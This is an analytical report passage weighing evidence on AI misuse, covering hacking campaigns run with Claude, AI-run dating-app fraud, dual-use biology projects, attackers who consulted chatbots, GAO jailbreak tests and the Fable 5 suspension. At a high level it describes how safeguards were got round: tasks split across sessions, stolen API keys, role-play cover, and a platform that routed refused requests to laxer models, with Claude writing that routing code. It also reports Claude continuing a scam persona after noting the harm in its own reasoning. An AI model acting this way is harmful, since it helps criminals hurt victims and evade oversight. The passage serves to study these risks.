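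The third group spoke Chinese and probably worked from Changsha, in Hunan province. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group targeted about fifty organizations. It took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

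The group also set Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock, including while the operators were away. The search found several in a major intrusion-detection product, and the group confirmed them in its own laboratory. Another search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month. Automated searches turn up many flaws that don't work in practice, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of these did.

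The fourth attacker was a French-speaking activist who worked alone and targeted European political parties, news organizations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The activist combined such data with tens of millions of entries from older breaches and built a dark web search service that let anyone look up a political movement's supporters by name. The service could put people in physical danger.

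The table lists the four cases and two others from the same report, a spyware project and a dating-app fraud, for which Anthropic describes how Claude responded. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. A reseller sells other people access to a model, often without the developer's permission.

| Actor | Route of access to Claude | Did the actor have to defeat safeguards? | Damage |
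|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Not stated | Not stated | Mail from at least eight organizations, 300,000 identity records, drone software |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Accounts, plus API keys stolen from victims | Not stated | Over a terabyte from one company, and data from thousands of organizations through another |
| Hunan group | Accounts of unstated origin | Not stated | Student data, citizens' records, access to a retailer's live systems |
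| Lone hacktivist | Stolen API keys | Not stated | Access to at least 14 organizations, and 12 to 26 gigabytes of stolen data |
| Iranian spyware developer | Free accounts | Yes. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the developer split up the work | None reported, since the developer used Claude to build and test tools |
| Chinese dating-app studio | Resellers | No. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play | At least 25,000 people chatted with profiles that the studio advertised as human |

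### From one campaign to many

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group whose AI carried out attacks largely on its own. In September 2026, it reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from intelligence services to individuals. This is partly because anyone can now download free software that connects a model to hacking tools and guides it through an attack. Two of the attackers in the September report, including the lone hacktivist, used such software.

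OpenAI's reports give a milder picture. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods, not building new ones around it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) mentions Russian-speaking groups that tried to use ChatGPT to refine parts of their malware. The cases listed in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are mostly covert influence campaigns and scams, and none is labeled as hacking.

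The contrast might mean that attackers gave AI much more to do between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. The capability reply predicts this, since the models became much better at hacking over the same period. But the two companies have different customers and choose their cases differently. Anthropic was looking for novel operations, and an attack that runs itself is more novel than a hacker asking for help with a script. The increase from one campaign to several is better evidence of a trend because the same company described both, though it may also have gotten better at spotting them.

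OpenAI's October 2026 report on influence operations described a Russian one that reached further than any the company had disrupted before. The operation set up a fake research center in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated it a five on a six-point scale of impact because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly on its material. The operators used the model for paperwork, and much of the deception depended on real employees who interviewed real experts.

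### Fraud

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes a criminal group that probably operated from Poipet, a Cambodian city with a history of scam compounds. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts and police officers. They used ChatGPT to create these personas, translate messages to victims and forge documents. They also used it for office work, such as staff announcements and records of employees' debts and fines. Some of this material suggested forced labor, and OpenAI notes that people who conduct scams can be victims themselves.

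The scammers' own messages suggest the network had contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. If the figures are right, this was a fairly ordinary scam operation, and AI made it easier to run in several languages.

The dating-app studio in Anthropic's report is a better example of what AI changes. The studio, based in China, ran more than 20 dating apps for American users, who paid to keep talking to their matches. About three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, to reassure those who were suspicious. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 different people.

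That is almost 170,000 messages a day. Assuming a person could write 500 a day, the studio would have needed more than 300 workers. A scam compound can find that many people, as the history of Poipet shows, but a small company would struggle to. Anthropic found that the scale was new but not the technique, since it had caught someone selling AI-written dating messages to scammers in 2025.

### How much of the harm the model caused

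The earlier formula implied that misuse should be visible first in crimes that many people attempt, and these cases fit. Hackers and fraudsters are numerous, and they used the models to do real damage to thousands of organizations and many more individuals. The argument from limited harm therefore fails if "harm" includes ordinary crime, but it still holds for catastrophes. As far as anyone has reported, none of the hacking cases caused deaths or disabled essential services. The closest was a claim by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates that they could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of one company's customers.

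It is harder to tell how much of the damage would have happened without AI. The ShinyHunters collective is known for thefts of this kind, and Russian intelligence can read other governments' mail without a chatbot. Anthropic tries to estimate uplift by judging how much AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth. But its investigators never see the same attackers working without AI, so they can't make the kind of comparison that Hong and colleagues made between two randomly chosen groups of novices. If an intrusion takes three hours, we don't know whether the same people would otherwise have needed four hours or three days.

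Some of Anthropic's own observations suggest moderate uplift. Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The hacktivist did use a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common website program, and the Hunan group found flaws of its own, so Anthropic must mean the general kind of attack. It also reports that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. In its view, AI mainly reduces the cost of an attack and leaves the potential payoff about the same.

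Even if AI only makes existing attacks cheaper, it can lead to a lot more crime. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes $5,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $3,000 on average, so it isn't worth doing. If AI reduces the work to $1,000, every such firm becomes worth attacking. We would expect to see more victims in total, especially small ones, and insurers and police are better placed to count them than AI developers are.

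The hacktivist is probably the best example of large uplift, because one person did what would normally take a team, including programming a search service for millions of records, but we don't know how skilled that person was beforehand. The Hunan students were learning the trade, and the other operators seem to have known it well. Hong and colleagues suggested that people who understand a field get more out of a model than beginners do, and the hacking cases fit that pattern. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its cases show something slightly different, that small groups can now work like large ones.

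### Stolen keys and innocent-looking requests

Much of this misuse seems to have happened without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes attackers who used stolen access, split their work into harmless-looking pieces or invented a cover story. It doesn't say whether any of the four main hacking groups used a universal jailbreak, so their doing without one is a reasonable inference from the cases.

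Stolen access supports the worst-case argument less than it appears to. A stolen key gives an attacker free use of the model and hides them, because their activity appears under the key owner's name. The hacktivist mixed attack traffic with the owners' normal traffic for a month, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys therefore help people get around monitoring and bans, but they don't bypass refusal training, so Claude could still refuse the work.

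The case of the Iranian spyware developer shows most clearly why Claude agreed. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The developer then split the project into pieces that looked like ordinary web programming and spread them over many small sessions, and Claude's safeguards worked less consistently. Anthropic found that people developing conventional weapons used the same tactic. These cases illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model usually lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful.

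This tactic suits hacking particularly well because companies pay honest people to attack their systems, so a professional tester and a thief may ask a model for the same thing. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. If a company can't tell testers from thieves when it pays a reward, a model has little chance of doing so from a single request.

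The dating apps needed even less disguise. The studio's instructions looked like those for any role-playing chatbot, and the deception wasn't visible within a conversation. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few cases, including when a user mentioned a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and continued anyway. That was a clear failure of the safeguards, but the studio didn't need a jailbreak.

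Refusals stop some misuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports on a much larger program of covert operations. Refusing to help plan a campaign has little effect if the person can plan it elsewhere.

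This evidence supports the skeptics on one point, since making models harder to jailbreak would have done little to stop most of the crime. It is less reassuring about the harm models can do. If attackers can get dangerous help by asking for it in pieces, a model that resists every jailbreak could still be used to do a great deal of harm, and the harm would grow with its abilities. Developers would have to rely more on linking requests across sessions and accounts, and on knowing who their customers are. Stolen keys matter partly because they undermine both of these defenses.

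### The missing models

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. Attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse of the strongest models it reported was a case of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers.

The absence of Fable 5 and Mythos cases isn't very informative by itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the public could have misused it for at most three of the nine months covered. Only selected organizations could use Mythos models. Someone who successfully misused either one might also have escaped notice, and would presumably have been more careful than the people Anthropic caught.

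Two other cases are better evidence because they show people trying and failing to reach the strongest models. A Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously robbed hotel-booking services tricked one AI company's testing system into revealing its API keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says they all failed.

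In the other case, the distillation attempt, Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, of trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities for its own use. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. If safeguards work as friction, people should leave the best-guarded model for a less guarded one, as Zhipu's staff apparently did. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, a competitor, and a company looking for training data may give up sooner than a spy would.

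If Anthropic is right about both cases, safeguards and restricted access are part of the reason that nobody has yet done anything terrible with the strongest models. Optimists then can't use the lack of catastrophe so far to argue that safeguards don't matter. But distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may shorten the time for which safeguards help. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when few of the answers concern those subjects. The copy doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Google has published its own account of distillation attempts. Some of the companies that Anthropic accuses, including Zhipu and Moonshot, release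 open-weight models. No developer can monitor how these are used, so their misuse won't appear in a threat report like Anthropic's.

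## Biological, chemical and explosive attacks: case reports and the historical record

The hackers and fraudsters whom developers caught wanted money, secrets or influence, but the worst-case argument mostly concerns people who want to kill, especially someone who uses a model to start an epidemic. The best-documented attackers who consulted chatbots used guns, knives and explosives. The known biological cases involve working scientists, and it is unclear whether any of them meant harm.

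### Scientists whose research could serve a weapon

Much research on dangerous germs is dual-use, meaning that the same results could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes five dual-use projects whose researchers used Claude. It believes no company had published evidence of this kind before. It did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries.

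In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators at Anthropic linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

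The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then added an automatic check that every sensitive request went to a less strict model instead of Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the developer had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

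Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The virus kills about half of the people with confirmed infections but doesn't yet spread efficiently from person to person, and a version that did could cause a pandemic. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, but the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help, and much less of it than a better model would have.

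In the other three cases, the classifier blocked little of the work. A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a whole grant application on how viruses related to smallpox disable the body's defenses. The applicant proposed to weaken the virus, which is also how scientists make some vaccines. Two other researchers used Claude to catalog venoms and redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims such as new painkillers. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports for a national research program. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it expected work like this to get through.

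Anthropic writes of the scientists in these cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It calls the cases "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of state-linked research efforts that routinely evade its access controls. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* says the cases "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use such abilities for a weapon, but Anthropic wrote that about its laboratory evaluations.

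The same caution applies to the largest number in this part of the report, the roughly 35 separate research efforts that Anthropic found in 30 days of activity it associates with institutions of hostile states. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential, so the figure is not a count of suspected weapons projects.

A scientist with innocent intentions may still be working for a weapons program. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. But the same reasoning would cast suspicion on almost any virology laboratory that works for a government. Anthropic also withheld the names, so outsiders can't check its judgments.

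The cases are better evidence about safeguards than about weapons. The bird flu researcher and the platform both turned to less guarded models, as the friction explanation predicts. The researcher got weaker help, but the platform's customers may have lost little, depending on how good the competitor's model was. Anthropic mentions attempts to evade its classifiers but describes no universal jailbreak in any of the five cases. It concludes that classifiers alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in advanced biology, and that developers should offer the strongest biological abilities only to verified users.

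### A rocket test in Yemen

One of Anthropic's cases about conventional weapons involved a project that reached the physical world. A group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. It used several copies of Claude in place of a team of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions.

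The group then test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours it was asking Claude why the test had apparently failed.

The group had plenty of advice and failed at a physical step, which fits the prediction in the earlier discussion of practical bottlenecks. One failed test is weak evidence, though, since professional engineers' rockets also fail. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so the ban may not have stopped the project. Anthropic has no evidence that the group deployed a working weapon.

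### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a US Army Special Forces soldier, had fatally shot himself. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and warned him against illegal activity. Nothing in this account suggests that he used a jailbreak.

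The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect’s Use of ChatGPT* reports that the explosion left seven people with minor injuries. That result hardly supports the local sheriff's description of the use of AI as a "game changer". The attacker was also a trained soldier, who presumably knew more about explosives than most people.

In May 2025, a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber and injuring four other people. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that the bomber had researched powerful explosions with a chat program, which officials did not name. Officials also charged a second man, whom they suspect of helping to supply large amounts of chemicals. If they are right, the bomber got information from a chatbot but needed a person to help him get the materials. Officials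 did not say that anyone had bypassed the program's safeguards.

A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and injured six. The student accused of it has pleaded not guilty. His chat logs, obtained by a reporter for Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), show that he messaged ChatGPT more than 6,600 times in a year. Over nearly three hours on the morning of the shooting, he asked eight questions about firearms and eleven about mass shootings. He also asked when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered all of these questions in detail.

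Many of those questions would be harmless from someone else, since gun owners ask how their guns work and students ask when a building is crowded. But the logs also include dozens of conversations about loneliness, extremist violence and suicide, in which ChatGPT responded with sympathy and crisis hotlines. A person who read the whole history would have been alarmed, so this looks much more like a failure of monitoring than of refusal training. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. The company denies his allegations and says it doesn't tolerate the use of its tools for violence.

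An 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes months of conversations in which ChatGPT advised her on guns and on a part she had made with a 3D printer. OpenAI's monitoring worked at first, and the company closed one of her accounts in June 2025 because of what she wrote about gun violence. Some employees wanted to alert the police, but the company decided against it. She got around the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the police had identified her as the shooter.

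HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that the British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024 heard of more than 30 attacks that AI had helped to plan, which together killed more than 70 people. One was a stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025, before which ChatGPT allegedly gave a 16-year-old a map of a school campus. Another was a bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, linked to al-Qaeda, whose bomb-maker researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube.

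The total works out to a little over two deaths per attack and includes everyone who died, whether or not the AI's help made a difference. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so some of its other details may be unreliable.

OpenAI's testimony to the inquiry is more useful for estimating how many people want to kill. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement about plans for attacks that it considered credible and imminent. That is a rate of more than 800 a year from one company, though some referrals may concern the same person and some people might never have acted. Violent intent therefore doesn't seem especially rare among hundreds of millions of users. But someone who plans to attack a school with a gun may have no interest in spreading a disease.

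Organized groups use chatbots too. Ingram's *The Handler Was the App* describes a July 2026 study by the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. They described using AI to design bombs, fix weapons, plan logistics and avoid detection, and they had been trained to use it. Ingram calls this the first field evidence of a terrorist organization making advanced AI part of its operations. Less than a year earlier, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) had set out to explain why terrorists were adopting AI relatively slowly. Former fighters' memories can't show which attacks would have failed without a chatbot, but they make it harder to argue that terrorists have ignored the technology.

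### Did these attackers need a jailbreak?

According to investigators and reporters, the attackers described above asked plain questions more often than they used tricks. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) says that many models it tested gave meaningful help toward a bomb or a mass-casualty attack when asked "simple, single-shot questions". The German broadcaster DW reports that the organization sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases. According to HeadTopics, ChatGPT refused 48 percent of the requests, and other models refused 80 percent.

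Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had to bypass safeguards when they secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They asked two for help with a mass-casualty bombing and two for help with an attack on the power grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), all four at first refused, deleted information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO considered the resulting plans largely viable.

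GAO's investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the plans were not purely the chatbots' work. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions one plan for a date with no scheduled event, and others with inaccurate maps. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had been any better than an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the answers and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, though GAO didn't verify this.

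GAO's test therefore shows that an attacker can get help from the leading chatbots within a day, but not how useful that help is. The same uncertainty applies to every attack described here. A gunman who learns from ChatGPT when a building is busy could have learned the same thing by watching the building. The more worrying possibility is that a chatbot that always answers, however often someone raises the subject, helps them go from fantasizing about an attack to planning one. Chat logs can show this change happening, but not whether the person would have made a plan without the chatbot.

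### One fatal biological attack in about forty years

Biological attacks were extremely rare long before chatbots existed. According to Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, only the 2001 anthrax letters have killed anyone since the 1980s, killing five people. The other attacks she lists include a salmonella attack meant to influence a local election and two attempts to send ricin, a poison, by mail.

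Chemical attacks have a worse record, but even the best-known one did less harm than planned. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that the cult had planned a much more effective release method that could have killed hundreds or thousands.

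Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience, who thought germs are bad weapons as well as hard to make. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and can't vaccinate their own side without giving the plan away. Someone who wants to cause harm will usually have more success with a gun, a bomb or a cyberattack. The attackers in the cases above fit this pattern, since they chose weapons they could get and understood.

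People also rarely have both the skill and the intent to carry out an attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, Transformer notes, and almost none of the recipients attack anyone. David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit that works on long-term risks, told the magazine that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and are busy with other things. In the recent cases, the scientists in Anthropic's reports had laboratories and expertise but gave no clear sign of wanting to hurt people, while the bombers and gunmen gave no sign of being able to grow a virus.

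Money doesn't remove the obstacles to using chemical, biological and radiological weapons. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, notes that al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s. The group may have developed workable chemical devices, but it never showed a serious ability to use any of these weapons.

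Two experts estimated for Olvera how many Americans have the means to misuse the genetic code of a virus.

| | Matt Sharkey (RAND) | Michael Montague (Archimedes Network) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 biology professors and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry scientists and technicians |
| Whom he rules out | People without the basic skills or equipment, then the two thirds who wouldn't work out the method by themselves | Nine in ten people who lack one kind of specialist knowledge, nine in ten laboratories without the right equipment, and 99 in 100 people who couldn't work unnoticed for long enough |
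| Who is left | 6,000 to 10,000 academics, and 1.5 to 3 times as many with the private sector | 40 to 70 |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 90 to 250, even before Sharkey adds the private sector. The two men disagreed mainly about how hard one late step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. If one person in 10,000 wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about one among Sharkey's academics and almost certainly none in Montague's group.

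### Will the barriers last?

Olvera believes near-term AI may change little. She accepts that chatbots make some steps in a biological attack easier, including non-biological ones such as buying supplies without attracting attention. But chatbots also make bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so someone choosing a weapon still has the same reasons to avoid germs.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of terrorism, in which terrorists have generally preferred cheap, reliable and easily available tools and have rarely innovated at the frontiers of knowledge. The article finds that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but finds little evidence of new abilities. It also warns that the money and attention governments spend on hypothetical catastrophes can't go to more likely threats, such as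 cyberattacks by hostile states.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give expert help to people who have the intent but not the skill. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Transformer quotes, he worries that many people might want to kill on a huge scale, and that if it became easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it." Olvera's point about relative ease doesn't fully answer him. Someone settling a grievance will probably still choose a gun over a virus, but a gun is no use for killing millions, and for a person who wants to do that, it matters only whether the virus has become possible.

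The two sides also disagree about tacit knowledge. Jasper Götting and his colleagues at SecureBio wrote a test of laboratory troubleshooting meant to measure this kind of skill, and in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on it. Götting suspects that people call some knowledge tacit because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of practice, whereas a model can. If he is right, much of what seemed to require experience really requires information. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is evidence against his view, at least for 2025, because access to models that good at troubleshooting didn't help noticeably more people complete the central tasks.

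He also points out that developers mostly test whether a model can help make a pathogen, and pay less attention to how an attack would be carried out. Aum Shinrikyo had sarin but failed to release it effectively, and models now do well at planning and logistics. This is perhaps the best reason to take the Nigerian interviews seriously, since logistics was one of the uses the former fighters described.

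If AI gave everyone the specialist knowledge that Montague thinks nine in ten people lack, his estimate in the table above would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700 people. If AI explained the method to everyone who couldn't work it out alone, Sharkey's estimate of the number of academics would triple, to between 20,000 and 30,000. Those are large increases, but they would add people who already work in a laboratory, not untrained people without one. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed likewise worry more about a disgruntled virologist than about a novice.

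The remaining barriers are equipment, materials and time to work unobserved. Governments can strengthen these directly, but they haven't always done so. In early 2026, according to Transformer, US law did not require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check whether a customer was ordering something dangerous. If barriers like these have kept attacks rare, they will last only as long as somebody maintains them, and cheap automated laboratories could weaken them even if chatbots stop improving.

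### How much a quiet record can show

Georgetown's Steph Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Computer security experts can study a huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks to learn what stops an attacker. With so few biological attacks to study, she said, nobody can be sure that a lack of knowledge is the barrier.

Years without a fatal attack are also weak evidence that AI has made no difference. At a normal rate of one fatal attack in about 40 years, the chance of seeing none in the four years since chatbots became popular is about 90 percent if AI has made no difference, and about 37 percent if it has made such attacks ten times as frequent. The absence of attacks therefore favors "no difference" by only about 2.5 to 1, or 1.25 to 1 if the tenfold increase began just a year ago. It would take about ten years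 without a fatal attack to favor "no difference" by ten to one, and AI would have to stay at the same level throughout.

Even the normal rate is a guess. One event in 40 years is statistically compatible with a true rate of anywhere from one every seven years to one in more than a thousand. No attack in those 40 years killed on a massive scale, but a risk of 5 percent a year would still produce such a record about one time in eight. A tenfold uplift would raise a yearly risk of 0.05 percent to half a percent, but with a yearly risk of 5 percent it would make a catastrophe likely within a few years. We can't tell with any confidence from the historical record which of these situations we are in.

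Counting attempts would be more informative than counting successful attacks. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, as in the earlier illustration, the police, suppliers of laboratory materials and AI companies should notice some of the failures. A tenfold rise in attempts would be visible years before a tenfold rise in deaths. OpenAI already counts the people it refers to the police, and a regular breakdown of those referrals by type of weapon would be a better warning sign than the number of attacks in a year.

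## The Fable 5 suspension: a case study in how much one jailbreak matters

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two of the world's most capable models because of a single jailbreak. Officials were responding to a demonstration by researchers rather than an attack, as the worst-case argument recommends. Whether they overreacted depends mainly on how much the jailbreak added to the tools attackers already had. The dispute also pushed AI companies to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

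### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. The same day, it gave the less guarded Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before the release.

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

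After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive on Friday, June 12. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and US rules can treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export. The directive therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, calls this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

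The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

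Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. This order makes some sense because Anthropic chose who could use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5 and try to jailbreak it.

### What the fix changed

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

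Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users also complained that it was refusing basic biology questions.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in Amazon's test. If both statements are right, someone who tries the technique now may get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards stop them. The fix would then do little to prevent people from finding those vulnerabilities, but it would still help by keeping attackers from extending the technique to tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

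### The government's reasons

Much of what the public knows about the government's concern comes from Anthropic, which complained that it had received no detailed written support for the decision. Even so, one can reconstruct a serious case for acting from the public facts.

By Anthropic's account, the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, and outsiders got past the safeguards within three days of the release. On June 12, officials could not be sure that the technique would work only on the examples in Amazon's report. If it worked more broadly, waiting a few weeks might have let foreign intelligence agencies use something close to Mythos 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that more limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when aimed at high-risk domains. They mention the Fable 5 case as an example, though they call it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

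David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. If that is true, the directive was a way to force a fix, and it worked in under three weeks. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government after June 12, but it doesn't mention any earlier request or how it responded. The new classifier shows that Anthropic could reduce the problem, but not whether it had earlier refused to.

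The two sides had already clashed in February, when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute is a reason to be careful with either side's description of the other, though it doesn't show that the June directive continued it.

### Could other models do the same?

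Anthropic's main defense was to compare Fable 5 with other models. It reports that "many less capable models", including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. It also says that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit, and it lists eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

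If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing. They could have gotten the same exploit from a weaker model, and the government's suspension of Fable 5 would have left eight other products with the same capability.

But Anthropic was judging its own product, which it wanted back on sale. It published the names of the models but not the prompts, the number of attempts or how often each model succeeded. Those details matter because finding a flaw is much easier for a model that is pointed at the faulty part of a program than for one that has to search the whole program, and Anthropic doesn't say which of these it tested. It is also easier to confirm a flaw that somebody has already found than to find it.

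The comparison also covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Suppose the technique would have worked on a hundred other programs, and in five of them Fable 5 would have found flaws that no other model could. Repeating Amazon's examples on weaker models would not have revealed this. A handful of examples can't establish Anthropic's broader claim that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models.

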